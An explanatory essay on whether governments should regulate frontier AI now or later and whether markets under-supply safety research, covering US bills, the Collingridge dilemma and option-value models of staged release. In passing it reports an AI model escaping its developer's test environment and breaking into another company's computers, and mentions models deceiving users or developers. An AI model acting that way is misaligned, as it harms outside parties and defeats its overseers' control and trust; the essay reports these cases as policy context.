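# Should AI regulation wait, and do markets under-supply AI safety research?

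## What is in dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. People in the United States, Europe and elsewhere disagree about whether governments should regulate those companies now or later. Some economists, engineers and policy writers say governments should let people experiment with AI and learn from use before creating a regulator. Others say that waiting is unsafe. A related argument is that AI safety research benefits everyone but pays too little to whoever funds it, so governments have to make up the difference.

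The dispute involves at least three questions, though people often accept or reject all the claims together. Evidence about one question may be useless for answering another.

- When should binding rules on frontier AI start?
- Do companies, universities and governments, taken together, do too little safety and security research? This is work to make AI systems reliable, controllable, testable and hard to steal or misuse, as distinct from work to make them more capable.
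- If they do too little, who should pay for more?

### Why the answers can come apart

In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) warn against early rules. They think only specific, foreseeable and preventable harms justify restricting developers in advance. But they also list safety among the parts of AI that "may be easier to incentivize outside the private sector", and they want governments to encourage firms and universities to work together on such problems. Although they don't go as far as asking for a research budget, a reader could accept their argument and conclude that a regulator would be a mistake today and that public money for university safety research would be well spent.

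It is just as coherent to call for rules without calling for research funding. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate. They asked for mandatory government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits of AI models. The letter doesn't mention research funding, so it gives no sign that the signatories oppose it, but their case for rules doesn't depend on it.

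A separate question is whether there is a shortage of safety research at all. Bryan and Teodoridis raise the possibility that companies will make AI more controllable for ordinary commercial reasons. A company that sells a coding assistant wants it to do what the programmer asked, so competition for customers could produce better methods of control as a by-product. Someone convinced by this may think the shortage is small and still want a regulator, because a company that knows how to make a model safe may not take the time to do it.

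Even people who agree that markets under-supply AI safety research can disagree about who should pay for it. In medicine, the cost is shared. Drug companies pay for most trials of their own products, because regulators won't approve a drug without them, while taxpayers pay for much of the basic biology. A government could fund AI safety research through grants, require companies to do it, or make companies pay for any damage their models cause and let them decide how much research is worth funding.

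### What people mean by regulation

"Regulating AI" can mean a wide range of measures, and bills before the US Congress now include examples of most of them. A person who opposes it may be thinking of a licence for every new model and have no objection to a duty to report accidents.

Some public bodies don't regulate. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models and funds safety research, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tests models. If such a body publishes an alarming result, a company may well act on it, but the body cannot make the company act. A watchdog is a public body with legal power to inspect AI developers and order changes, so it can make a company act.

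The lightest binding rules are duties to report. The SAFE AI Act, a proposal from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, includes several. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would require developers to have safety frameworks, which set out how a company manages the dangers of its models, and to report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. A reporting duty on its own leaves the company free to release whatever it likes, but it gives the government information that the company might have preferred to keep private and that a purely scientific body has to ask for.

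Other duties concern how a company builds and runs its systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down those systems.

Required tests go further, and proposals for them differ. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the SAFE AI Act with two other bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. But MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the evaluating to independent organisations, while SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use. SAFE would also require models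 to meet safety standards that the government sets, whereas FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards.

Approval before release is stricter than a power to block, although the two sound alike. With a power to block, a company may release its model unless officials step in. With approval before release, it may not release the model until a regulator permits it. The difference shows when officials are slow, short of staff or unsure what a test result means: their silence lets the model out in one case and holds it back in the other. MONITOR would require approval. (Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising, in effect, what the Trump administration already does, though on paper its agreement with the companies is voluntary.)

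Some proposals would regulate the development of AI models as well as their release. SAFE would let CAISI require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, which would greatly expand the power of what is now a testing body. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a bill that goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds human abilities, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry.

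All of these are rules in advance, which apply before any harm has occurred. Rules after the fact respond to harm already seen, through liability, enforcement or new law. Bryan and Teodoridis group a regulator's options into restrictions in advance, withdrawal of a product from the market, and liability for harm. They say each could in principle align a company's incentives with the public interest, and that which works best depends on how much the regulator knows about the risks. Many proposals mix them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would combine a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions.

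When to pass a law is a separate question from whether the law should apply before or after an accident. A liability law that Congress passed tomorrow would change how companies behave immediately, because they would expect to pay for accidents, even if no court heard a case for years. So someone can want regulation now but only through liability, or want approval before release but only in five years, once tests are good enough to base approval on.

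### The Collingridge dilemma

Much of the argument about timing goes back to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

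Cars show the problem with regulating a technology late. Scientists traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust only in the 1950s. By then many people owned cars, whole cities depended on them, and an industry was ready to argue against controls. Governments eventually cleaned up car exhaust, but they had to do it with millions of dirty cars already on the road.

The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, illustrates the difficulty of regulating early. Bryan and Teodoridis searched the first draft, which was more than 100 pages long, and found that it never used the words "large language model" or "generative". Its drafters were worried about discrimination and surveillance, which were reasonable concerns in 2021. Within three years, regulators' main concern had become large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots.

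Legislatures also face what legal scholars call the pacing problem, which is that legal institutions cannot change as fast as technology does. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the Collingridge dilemma and cites work on generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. The slowness of legislatures is a reason to begin early, even though ignorance about a technology's effects is a reason to wait.

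*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He advised favoring decisions that people can correct. Genus and Stirling explain that, for him, a good decision under ignorance is one whose mistakes are quick to discover and inexpensive to fix. He therefore preferred options with low fixed costs, and wanted to keep several technologies available so that society would not depend on any single one. He also thought that competition between firms or nations makes correction harder, because everyone races along the same path and nobody explores the others.

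Under this advice, a government deciding when to regulate AI should consider how hard the industry will be to change later if it waits. It should also consider how hard its own rule will be to change if it acts now, since companies build their businesses around rules too.

Later writers have proposed other solutions. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two options, which are to keep regulation flexible enough to follow the evidence or to study the futures a technology might lead to before they arrive, including how people would react to different rules. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, want a standardised and independently verified system to track the harms of AI. This would reduce the ignorance directly, but only about harms that have already begun to appear.

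*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, compares the dilemma with several decades of experience and rejects its most pessimistic reading. Managing a risk takes both knowledge and control, and strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Aviation is the encouraging case. Engineers have never been able to calculate every way an airliner might fail, but competent organisations run standardised equipment with several layers of backup, and almost no one disputes the need for strict control. The discouraging cases include technologies that share little beyond a name, among which the article lists artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. A law aimed at such a broad label tends to cover harmless activities and miss dangerous ones, and researchers can get around it, as they did with early attempts to ban cloning.

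That description fits AI in general better than frontier AI. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a regulator at least knows whom to watch. Frontier AI is more like aviation in this respect. Regulators' knowledge is less comparable, because aviation regulators learned from long experience with equipment that changed little, whereas an AI company may replace its best model within months.

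### Externalities, spillovers and public goods

The argument about research uses three terms from economics. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the parties to the transaction have little reason to consider it. For example, a factory and its customers agree on a price, but people downstream get the water the factory pollutes. An example in AI is a model that escapes from its developer's test environment and breaks into another company's computers, which Jacobs says has already happened. The other company bears a cost that the developer did not have to count when deciding how carefully to run the test.

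A spillover is a benefit of research that goes to people who didn't pay for it. For example, a baker who spends a year finding a way to keep bread fresh for longer pays for all the failed loaves, and the baker across the street can copy the result in a week. Similarly, if a company develops and publishes a method for detecting when an AI model is deceiving its users about what it knows or is doing, competitors can check their own models with it without having paid for the research, and their customers are safer too.

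A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who don't pay. A street lamp is an example, because one passer-by's use of the light leaves no less for the next, and the owner can't switch it off only for those who haven't contributed. The published detection method has both properties. If it were kept secret, any number of companies could still use it without leaving less for others, but its owner could refuse to share it. So whether safety research is a public good depends largely on whether the people who do it publish.

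Harmful externalities are the usual argument for rules, taxes or liability, and spillovers are the usual argument for subsidy. Bryan and Teodoridis explain that a government has to encourage research because others build on it, while discouraging work on harmful technology, often in the same companies. They also note that markets tend to underpay for all kinds of innovation. Research that makes AI more capable has spillovers too, so spillovers alone do not show that safety research is more under-supplied than other research.

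### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States has a voluntary accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. It commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and review by their boards. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that, according to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have promised to hire the auditors by 31 December. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Congress is considering several bills but has passed none, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. The European Union already has a binding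 law, the AI Act, but has extended some of its deadlines.

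## The arguments for waiting and for acting early

Economists are arguing about whether Congress should hurry to pass the bills it is considering. In July 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University and three other researchers released a four-sentence statement on AI and the economy. According to the accompanying announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates. The signatories think AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They want policymakers and others to act now to understand the economics of such AI, and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing people.

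The statement doesn't propose any particular rule, and the only risk it names is large-scale job displacement. Many people who want to regulate frontier AI worry more about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The signatories come from the left and the right, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen among them. Axios attributes this range to the statement's wording, which the organisers kept short and vague. So a signature doesn't show whether the signatory wants a regulator. Ryan Bourne, who hosts a podcast for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says at least two signatories want companies to convince a regulator that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. Cowen wrote three months later that AI could stay lightly regulated for now.

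John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected on X that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and he argued this at greater length on Bourne's podcast. He and others who favour waiting rely on several arguments, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

### Nobody can foresee the harms

To write a rule in advance, regulators have to identify a harm or a practice that will cause one. But people have a poor record of predicting what a new technology will do. If both premises are true, early rules will mostly target the wrong harms, and companies and their customers will still pay for compliance.

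Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to start preparing for very powerful AI now, but they also give two examples of legislation that technology overtook. Congress tried to anticipate the effects of home taping in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. The bill would not have covered R1, because the final training run of its underlying model apparently cost less than $6 million.

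Cochrane draws a general rule from history. *Cochrane's Law*, a commentary on an earlier essay of his, summarises the rule as saying that governments should not regulate AI until they have experience of what it does and what costs it imposes. Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also favours waiting, though he takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "we just don't know enough yet about the shape of this technology", and he fears that early rules would lock society into a bad arrangement.

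However, ignorance alone doesn't favour either side; one also needs a view about which mistakes would do more harm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reproduces a passage in which Cochrane disagrees with Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who later signed the July statement. Acemoglu had written that when people disrupt complex social and economic relations, "all kinds of unforeseen consequences can follow". He concluded that the matter was urgent, while Cochrane starts from much the same ignorance and concludes that governments should relax.

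A more practical reply is that many rules don't need a forecast. A duty to report serious accidents works whatever kind of accidents occur. Winter and Bullock also suggest if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event happens, and definitions that an agency can update without a new law. Uncertainty about the future is a much stronger argument against a law that bans a particular design or specifies a dollar figure.

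### Restrictions can preserve the ignorance behind them

The pseudonymous engineer prof serious (2026) argues in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* that when governments restrict a technology because nobody understands its risks, they prevent some of the experiments and testing that would help people understand them. The uncertainty remains, and so does the reason for the restriction. For example, if a government bans chatbots from answering medical questions because they might give dangerous advice, nobody in that country finds out how often they do, or whether people fare better with other advice they find online. The ban then looks as reasonable ten years later as it did at the start.

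But this conclusion follows only for rules that stop people from trying things. Other rules produce evidence, as drug approval does by requiring trials. (It does tend to produce only the evidence that the regulator asks for, and it delays whatever doctors would have learned from ordinary use.)

Letting companies experiment freely doesn't necessarily teach the public anything. If a model misbehaves in a company's internal test, the public learns only what the company chooses to publish. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made developers of the most advanced systems report the results of such tests to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months, and they note that the companies didn't object to the basic idea. The rule seems unlikely to have prevented any experiments. It lapsed as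 a proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

In the engineer's essay, prof serious accepts codes, standards and even criminal penalties where engineers have "a credible technical basis" for expecting a failure, but objects to rules that depend on conjecture. So the disagreement is partly about which AI harms are still conjecture. Winter and Bullock mention Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software, many of them critical. They think a company could probably have legally released a similarly capable model to the public without warning. Such a release could do damage in a known way, because criminals already exploit flaws of this kind.

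### Rules protect incumbents and outlast their reasons

Complying with a rule can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, but the large company can spread the cost over many more customers. Industries that stand to lose from a new technology already exist and have lobbyists, while many of the people who would gain from it don't know it yet. Legislatures seldom repeal the laws they pass. These premises imply that early rules will favour established companies, and will keep doing so after their original purpose has gone.

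Cochrane applies this to AI companies. On the Cato Institute's podcast, he said that a company that has put $100 billion into a model with a half-life of about six months badly wants to keep competitors out. He suspects this is why some AI companies welcome regulation. He compares them to bankers, whose proposed rules, he says, always end up helping banks. prof serious worries that engineers will build systems around a rule, and that repealing the rule won't change those systems.

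Nuclear power is one of Cochrane's main examples of a technology that governments shut down for a generation because of vague fears. Winter and Bullock largely agree with him about this example. They think cheap nuclear energy could have prevented hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, and that regulation kept it from being cheap.

Cowen's post of 22 October 2026 adds a reason to accept too little regulation for now. He believes that much of the American economy becomes overregulated once rules arrive. EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) quotes his prediction that "overregulation will have decades, maybe centuries, to catch up and even the ledger", and notes that he offered no data for it. His reasoning seems to be that too little regulation is a temporary mistake while too much tends to last, so a government that can't tell which mistake it is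 making should choose leniency.

Some of these problems have partial remedies. A legislature can exempt small companies, which is probably why SB 1047 had its $100 million threshold. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly, as DeepSeek showed, and Winter and Bullock admit that letting an agency update it gives unelected officials more power over an important technology. An expiry date can remove a rule that is no longer useful, but it can't undo the engineering already done to comply with it.

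Cowen's forecast can also support the opposite conclusion. If heavy regulation is coming anyway, it matters a great deal who writes it and how much they know. Winter and Bullock expect an unprepared government to regulate harshly and clumsily once it realises what is happening, so someone who fears overregulation has a reason to want competent officials in place early. Leniency could also allow permanent harm, which tightening the rules later would not undo.

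### Approval before release invites censorship

Cochrane regards chatbots as a means of communication because they pass knowledge from some people to others. He thinks that when governments regulate a means of communication in advance, they mainly censor it. On this view, a regulator with the power to approve models would soon be checking their answers to political questions. On the Cato Institute's podcast, he predicted that officials would begin by asking a model who really won the 2020 election, or what happened in Tiananmen Square.

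A legislature could try to prevent this by limiting what the regulator may consider. The law might let officials refuse a model that helps people build weapons or break into computers, but forbid them to consider its political opinions, with courts to enforce the limit. This protection would be incomplete, because a company that needs permission for a new model every few months has a strong reason to please the officials who grant it, and may change its model's answers before anyone orders it to.

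Recent events give the worry some weight. Winter and Bullock describe a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War in which the government appears to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. They think it is punishing the company for taking lawful positions in a contract negotiation. No law required approval of AI models, so the lack of such a law evidently doesn't protect a company from a hostile government. But Winter and Bullock answer fears about overzealous regulators by saying that Congress and the White House should supervise them, and the episode also weakens that answer because the pressure came from the executive branch.

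Cochrane's point is a serious objection to requiring approval before models are released, and a somewhat weaker one to a power to block them. It has little force against a duty to report accidents, or against making companies pay when their models damage someone's computers.

### Cochrane's demand for a market failure

Cochrane says he is embarrassed that the signatories ignored economists' standard procedure for deciding whether to regulate. Economists are supposed to presume that markets work, document a market failure, show how a rule would fix it, and consider how regulators might also fail. A market failure occurs when people trading freely end up with a worse result than they could have had, for instance because of an externality. Cochrane asks, "Where's the market failure?" and thinks nobody has named one.

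This is a fair criticism of the July statement. Losing a job to a cheaper method is painful, but economists don't usually count it as a market failure, because the same change benefits customers and other workers. Cochrane told the Cato Institute that mechanical looms cut the wages of skilled British weavers in the early 1800s while textile employment grew dramatically. He also noted that US unemployment was only 4.1 percent, and thinks governments can react to job losses "in real time if and when they occur". This is at least feasible for jobs, since the government publishes unemployment figures every month.

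The criticism is weaker when applied to frontier AI. When an AI system breaks into an outsider's computers, the damage is an ordinary externality. In a shorter version of their essay, Winter and Bullock also describe risks to national security and democratic stability as externalities. Another reply is that markets supply too little safety research. Also, no one publishes monthly figures on how often AI models deceive their developers, so a government that planned to react in real time might not know when to start. Still, Cochrane's procedure requires anyone proposing a rule to name a failure and then show that the rule would help.

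Cochrane also asks what market failure is holding back research on AI. He means economists' papers about AI's effects, not safety research, and he thinks there are already plenty of them. He credits government with having done a good job on some basic research.

### The aircraft analogy

The remaining argument for waiting comes from history. Cochrane said on the Cato Institute's podcast that airplanes were dangerous at first, but that nobody required a regulator "to tell Orville Wright which way to put the flaps on the airplane". People fixed problems as they came up. If earlier technologies became safe this way, and AI is similar to them, governments can wait for AI's problems to appear.

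He is right about the first two decades of flight. The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903, and Congress didn't regulate civil aviation until the Air Commerce Act of 1926. In 1908 an aircraft that Orville Wright was flying for the US Army crashed in Virginia and killed his passenger, Thomas Selfridge, but no federal safety law followed. Congress did fund research fairly early. In 1915 it created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which studied flight and had no power over manufacturers or pilots. European governments brought in rules sooner, and in 1919 a group of countries agreed in Paris that aircraft flying between them would need certificates of airworthiness and licensed crews.

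The American aviation industry eventually asked for regulation because its leaders thought commercial flying couldn't reach its potential until the federal government enforced safety standards. The 1926 act had the Commerce Department license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. So a regulator did much of the fixing that Cochrane describes, and it relied heavily on rules set in advance. Today a manufacturer must get approval for a new airliner design before the plane carries paying passengers.

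This history supports waiting while a technology is experimental, and requiring strict approval once the public depends on it. It is less clear which stage AI has reached. American airlines carried only about 6,000 passengers in 1926, so regulation began before most people had flown. AI companies already sell their products to the public worldwide, so in terms of public use, AI is well past the point at which Congress stepped in. But AI is less well understood than aircraft were then. Winter and Bullock note that a model may have abilities that even its developers don't know about, and aircraft designers in 1926 didn't have that problem.

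Learning from accidents is also harder with AI than with aircraft. A plane crash is conspicuous and happens in one place, where investigators can examine the wreckage. An AI system can cause harm in many places, perhaps without anyone noticing for months. It can also harm people who have never used it, whereas most people who died in early plane crashes had chosen to fly. And anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can copy them without limit. But a company running a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for every customer within hours, which is an advantage over aircraft. It loses that advantage once it publishes the weights or someone steals them.

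### Some harms are irreversible

The case for acting early usually begins with permanent harms, because a government that waits for one to happen gets its evidence too late to use. The theft of a model's weights is one example, and a pandemic started by an engineered virus would be a far worse one. Only precautions that governments and companies take beforehand are useful against such harms.

Some scholars extend the argument by treating the harm from a catastrophe such as human extinction as infinite, so that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept the logic but doubt that governments can use it to decide what to do about AI. Powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the harm from restricting it could also be infinite. Restrictions in democracies might also leave the research to authoritarian states without making a catastrophe any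 less likely.

This is a good reply to people who want to halt AI research, but it doesn't discredit cheap precautions that would help in either case, such as guarding model weights against theft. Early rules can also do lasting damage, which worries Ball. Both sides can claim option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Waiting preserves the choice of how to regulate, while a precaution may preserve the choice of whether to let a dangerous model spread. Economists have formally modeled when each matters more.

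### Change may outrun legislatures

Waiting is safe only if a government can respond in time once a problem appears. The pacing problem makes that doubtful, even for harms that a government could have reversed at an earlier stage. Anton Korinek, one of the statement's organisers, notes in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI may give them a few years. In his words, "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". (Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia, on leave at Anthropic.)

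Winter and Bullock explain that a government needs years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and design powers that are both lawful and flexible. The US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Governments struggle to hire AI experts because companies can pay them many times a government salary. Even the UK AISI, with roughly ten times the funding of its US counterpart, has less than Winter and Bullock think a rational government would spend. Meanwhile, AI is speeding up its own development, and engineers at some frontier companies report that current models write most of the code for the next ones.

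Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's friend and longtime co-author, refused to sign the statement. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he agrees that AI will transform the economy but doubts that it will do so in an unprecedented way by 2030. He objects to "upstream governance", by which he means building new controls before anyone knows what AI's effects will be. Those effects may be mild, existing institutions may cope, and some of the new controls may be bad ideas. One of his readers answered that, after well over a decade, Congress still hasn't done anything about the harm social media does to children. The reader expects Congress to do nothing at all about AI if it waits for the effects to become clear.

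A slow legislature is also slow to correct its mistakes, which is the best reply to the argument that legislatures should act early because they are slow. Winter and Bullock make this point about a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Congress would have been unlikely to reverse the ban after passing it, and the same would be true of a badly designed safety law. So the slowness of legislatures is a poor argument for passing detailed rules early, but a good one for setting up an agency early that can act without waiting for Congress.

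### Demanding proof first favours inaction

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that the widely accepted principle of basing policy on evidence can go wrong. AI companies hold much of the evidence about the risks of their own systems, and they decide which risks to study and what to publish. If a government won't act without strong evidence, and doesn't require anyone to produce it, the companies it might regulate can influence when it acts. Some risks will go unregulated because nobody studied them. The paper compares this with the tobacco industry, which for decades answered warnings about smoking by calling for more research.

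On the other hand, a government that accepts weak evidence will end up acting on whatever frightens people at the time. prof serious fears that even an implausible concern can become a fixed constraint if it gets enough publicity. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom a friend asked to sign the July statement, made a similar objection in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*. The title comes from the politician's fallacy. In 2023 thousands of people signed a letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and McAfee wonders how many of them still think the pause would have been a good idea.

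The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the evidence dilemma. Measures that governments take early, on thin evidence, may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, with the added difficulty that AI's abilities can change faster than researchers can study them. Casper and his colleagues propose that governments begin with rules designed to produce evidence, such as requirements to document risks and report incidents. Such rules avoid much of the dilemma because they can be worth having even if the risks turn out to be small.

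### Where the camps agree

The two sides ask for many of the same things. For example, prof serious wants an observatory instead of rules against speculative harms. Its staff would have the technical skill to examine how people use AI and to detect harms as they emerge. The observatory would have access to relevant data, receive reports of incidents and near misses, and hear from people affected by AI. It would also have a direct route to bodies that could quickly order changes to a system or restrict a particular use. Those bodies could act on test results and near misses, before anyone was harmed.

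Winter and Bullock ask for reporting duties, outside audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models and better pay for the officials who do the testing. They also want to avoid overregulation for now, and they reject a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Even McAfee, in his rewrite of the July statement, kept the words "must act now" and asked for the ability to respond quickly and effectively to AI's challenges.

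An observatory would need some rules in place beforehand to work. It could rely on companies to report their failures voluntarily or on a legal duty to report, but companies don't always want to share this data, and voluntary reporting is least reliable when the news is bad. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, although the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of this duty unclear.

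The observatory's allies would also need legal power over AI companies, and a body with that power is effectively a watchdog. Here, the engineer who warns against premature regulation wants more immediate power over companies than Winter and Bullock do, since most of Winter and Bullock's proposals concern information, staff and security. They acknowledge the objection that officials who have the tools to intervene may start to see reasons to use them, but it applies at least as strongly to the observatory.

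Cochrane shares less of this common ground. He would want to see a market failure before creating any new government power, and he doubts that more study of AI's effects would reveal much.

The rest disagree mainly over what should happen when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company's tests don't settle whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the observatory plan, there may be no sign of harm to pass on, so the company can release the model. If the law required approval before release, the company would have to keep testing until it could satisfy the regulator.

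## Economic models of when to regulate

Economists can calculate the option value that both sides claim. They work out the best plan for a government that must decide once and for all, and the best plan for one that can change its mind after learning something. The difference in value between the two plans is the option value. If nothing the government might learn would change its decision, the option value is zero.

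### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an AI system yields benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. It has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it to everyone does harm worth 100. If the company releases it to everyone now, the benefits total 20 and the expected harm is 20 percent of 100, which is also 20. Releasing now is therefore worth 0, the same as a permanent ban.

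Now suppose the company first tries the system on a tenth of its users. In the first period the benefit is 1 and the expected harm is 2, so the trial loses 1 on average. But the company learns whether the system is dangerous, and then releases it only if it is safe. The chance that it is safe is 80 percent, so the expected benefit in the second period is 8. The whole plan is worth 1 − 2 + 8 = 7. Since both once-and-for-all decisions are worth 0, the option value is 7.

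Small changes to the example reverse the ranking. Suppose the company could release the system to everyone, notice the harm after one period, and limit it to 10 instead of 100. Releasing now would then be worth 10 − 2 + 8 = 16, which beats the trial. The company would learn as much from a full release as from the trial, and customers would get a full period of benefits.

Or suppose the trial reveals nothing, because the danger appears only when everyone uses the system. The government then knows no more than before, and a full release would still do more expected harm than good. The government should refuse it, so the plan is worth −1, the cost of the trial. Most real trials would fall in between. If a trial catches a dangerous system three times out of four, the plan is worth 3. If it catches one only half the time, the plan is again worth −1, because even after a clean result the system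 looks so risky that releasing it would gain nothing.

These are the values to society. A developer who collects all the benefits but bears only a tenth of the harm values releasing now at 20 − 2 = 18 and the trial at 1 − 0.2 + 8 = 8.8, so he will skip the trial unless someone requires it. He would choose the trial only if he bore more than about 61 percent of the harm.

### Why a tax on harm can fail

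The textbook remedy is to make the developer pay for all the harm, through liability or a tax. Economists call such a tax Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed it. If the developer in the example had to pay the full 100, and agreed that the chance of harm was 20 percent, he would value his choices as society does and would run the trial.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that this remedy fails when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose the developer thinks the chance of harm is 2 percent. Even though he would have to pay for any harm, he values releasing now at 18 and the trial at 10.6, so he releases now. He does so because he sincerely believes he is unlikely to owe anything, not because he hopes to avoid paying. He would prefer the trial only if he thought the chance of harm was above about 11 percent.

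Their own model has two periods, a single developer with an algorithm it has already designed, and many identical households. Some of the harm falls on the user, who allows for it when deciding how much to pay, and the rest falls on everyone. In the first period, the developer can release the algorithm to all households or test it on a limited group. A larger group is more likely to produce useful information. In the second period, the developer can expand the release or withdraw the algorithm.

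Let *u* be a user's gain minus any harm to that user, and let *e* be the expected harm that his use does to each of *N* households. Immediate release is good for society if *u* is at least *N* times *e*. (The full condition also includes any harm to the developer, which hardly matters when *N* is large.) The developer can charge a price equal to *u*. Without regulation, it compares that price only with the harm to itself, which is at most *e*, so it ignores nearly all of the harm.

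A regulator could avoid relying on the developer's forecast by charging in advance for the harm that the regulator itself expects. But an optimistic developer would still underestimate the harm to itself and overestimate the chance that a trial will end in a profitable release, so it would run too large a trial. To correct for this, the regulator would have to charge optimistic developers more, but it can't observe how optimistic a developer is, and developers would pay less if they pretended to be worried. A tax designed for the average developer would be too high or too low for most developers.

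The solution that Guerreiro and colleagues propose is to control the number of users directly, in two stages:

1. The regulator permits immediate release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. Otherwise it limits the developer to a trial of a set size, which works like a regulatory sandbox.
2. After the trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the algorithm to everyone or must withdraw it.

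The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the limit allows. The right limit depends on the later value of the information compared with the likely net harm now from adding each test user. Unlike liability, the limit also works when a company cannot pay for all the damage it does. Such a company can lose only what it owns, so liability gives it no reason to worry about damage beyond that amount, even if everyone agrees about the risk.

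This argument for approval before release has two limitations. First, the economists judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the two-stage rule holds back a good product, yet the result still counts as the best possible. Second, the finding against taxes applies only to ordinary ones, with a fixed rate per user. The paper's appendix describes a tax that works as well as the two-stage rule, but it takes away the developer's revenue unless the developer chooses exactly the right number of users, so it is effectively a quantity limit enforced by a fine.

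The paper gives little attention to irreversible releases. It treats them as a single decision, in which the regulator permits algorithms whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbids the rest. This leaves out the situation in the worked example, where the company can contain a small trial but can't undo a full release, and where a trial is especially useful.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as a case of a company choosing a limited release for reasons like those in their model. The project restricted the release of Claude Mythos in order to learn about its risks before wider use. In the economic model, however, an unregulated developer runs a trial only when it fears enough harm to itself. Glasswing is therefore evidence that companies will sometimes test first, but not that they will do so when the harm would fall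 entirely on other people.

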